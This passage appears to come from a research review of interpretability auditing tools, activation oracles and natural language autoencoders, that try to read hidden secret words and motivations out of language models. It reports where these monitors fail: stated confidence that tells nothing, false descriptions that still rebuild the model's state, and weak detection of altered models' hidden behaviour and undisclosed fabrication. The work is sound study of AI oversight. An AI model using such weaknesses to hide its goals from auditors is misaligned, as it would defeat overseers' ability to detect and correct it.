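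A linear probe showed that the information had reached the oracle, since it could identify the secret word from the oracle's late states far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word because the word was present throughout training, whatever the right answer was.

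This is a practical problem when no clean version of a model exists. Other researchers trained oracles from models that already had an unusual behaviour, and those oracles rarely identified it. The problem may not affect every decoder, since the autoencoder that began as a copy of the altered Haiku model helped reveal that model's motivation in some attempts.

### Confidence that carries no information

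Oracles usually give an answer whether or not they have good evidence for it. Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after naming a secret word. They also gave the oracle a list of all 20 words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The AUROC in the table measures how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle for | Correct, writing freely | Correct, choosing from 20 words | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of probability of chosen word |
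|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong.

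Nearly all the wrong written answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle still gave the correct word the highest probability among the 20 listed, so it often had the information but failed to express it. An auditor looking for an unknown motive, however, has no such list. In that case, asking the same question 20 times and measuring agreement among the answers worked much better than asking for a number, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89.

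### False descriptions that rebuild the state

Reconstruction error is a limited check on an autoencoder's descriptions. A poor description should produce a poor reconstruction, but a false description can still produce a good one. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the model expects a test" for one state and "the model expects a real user" for another. If we swap the two descriptions and retrain the reconstructor to match, the error is the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still explain it wrongly.

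*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this distinction. A model used the descriptions to score a true account of a state against false alternatives. It ranked the true account above accounts of other states in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent accounts that changed one to four claims about the same state, it ranked the true account higher in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance was 50%.

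In the summer of 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial guesses by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. When they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping to identify the state.

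They then asked Claude for guesses that were false but related to the text. Another Claude model judged whether the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages were true.

| Initial guesses | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | After | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

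The two autoencoders ended up reconstructing almost equally well, although one produced almost no plausible claims. Even with ordinary guesses, plausibility fell by nearly two-thirds while reconstruction improved. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have provided much of the information needed for reconstruction.

These percentages cover only claims about the passage, which a judge can check, not claims about what the model represents. They also come from a small model with limited training data. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, judges accepted 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so the fall from 21% to 7.6% may not occur in larger models.

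Dan Mossing, who helped develop the original method, later worked with Bazzani to reduce its false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), they let the verbaliser use states from several layers and positions. With these changes, it made fewer false claims and did better on tests that included finding latent knowledge and catching a fabrication the model had not disclosed. All the scores improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing scores worse.
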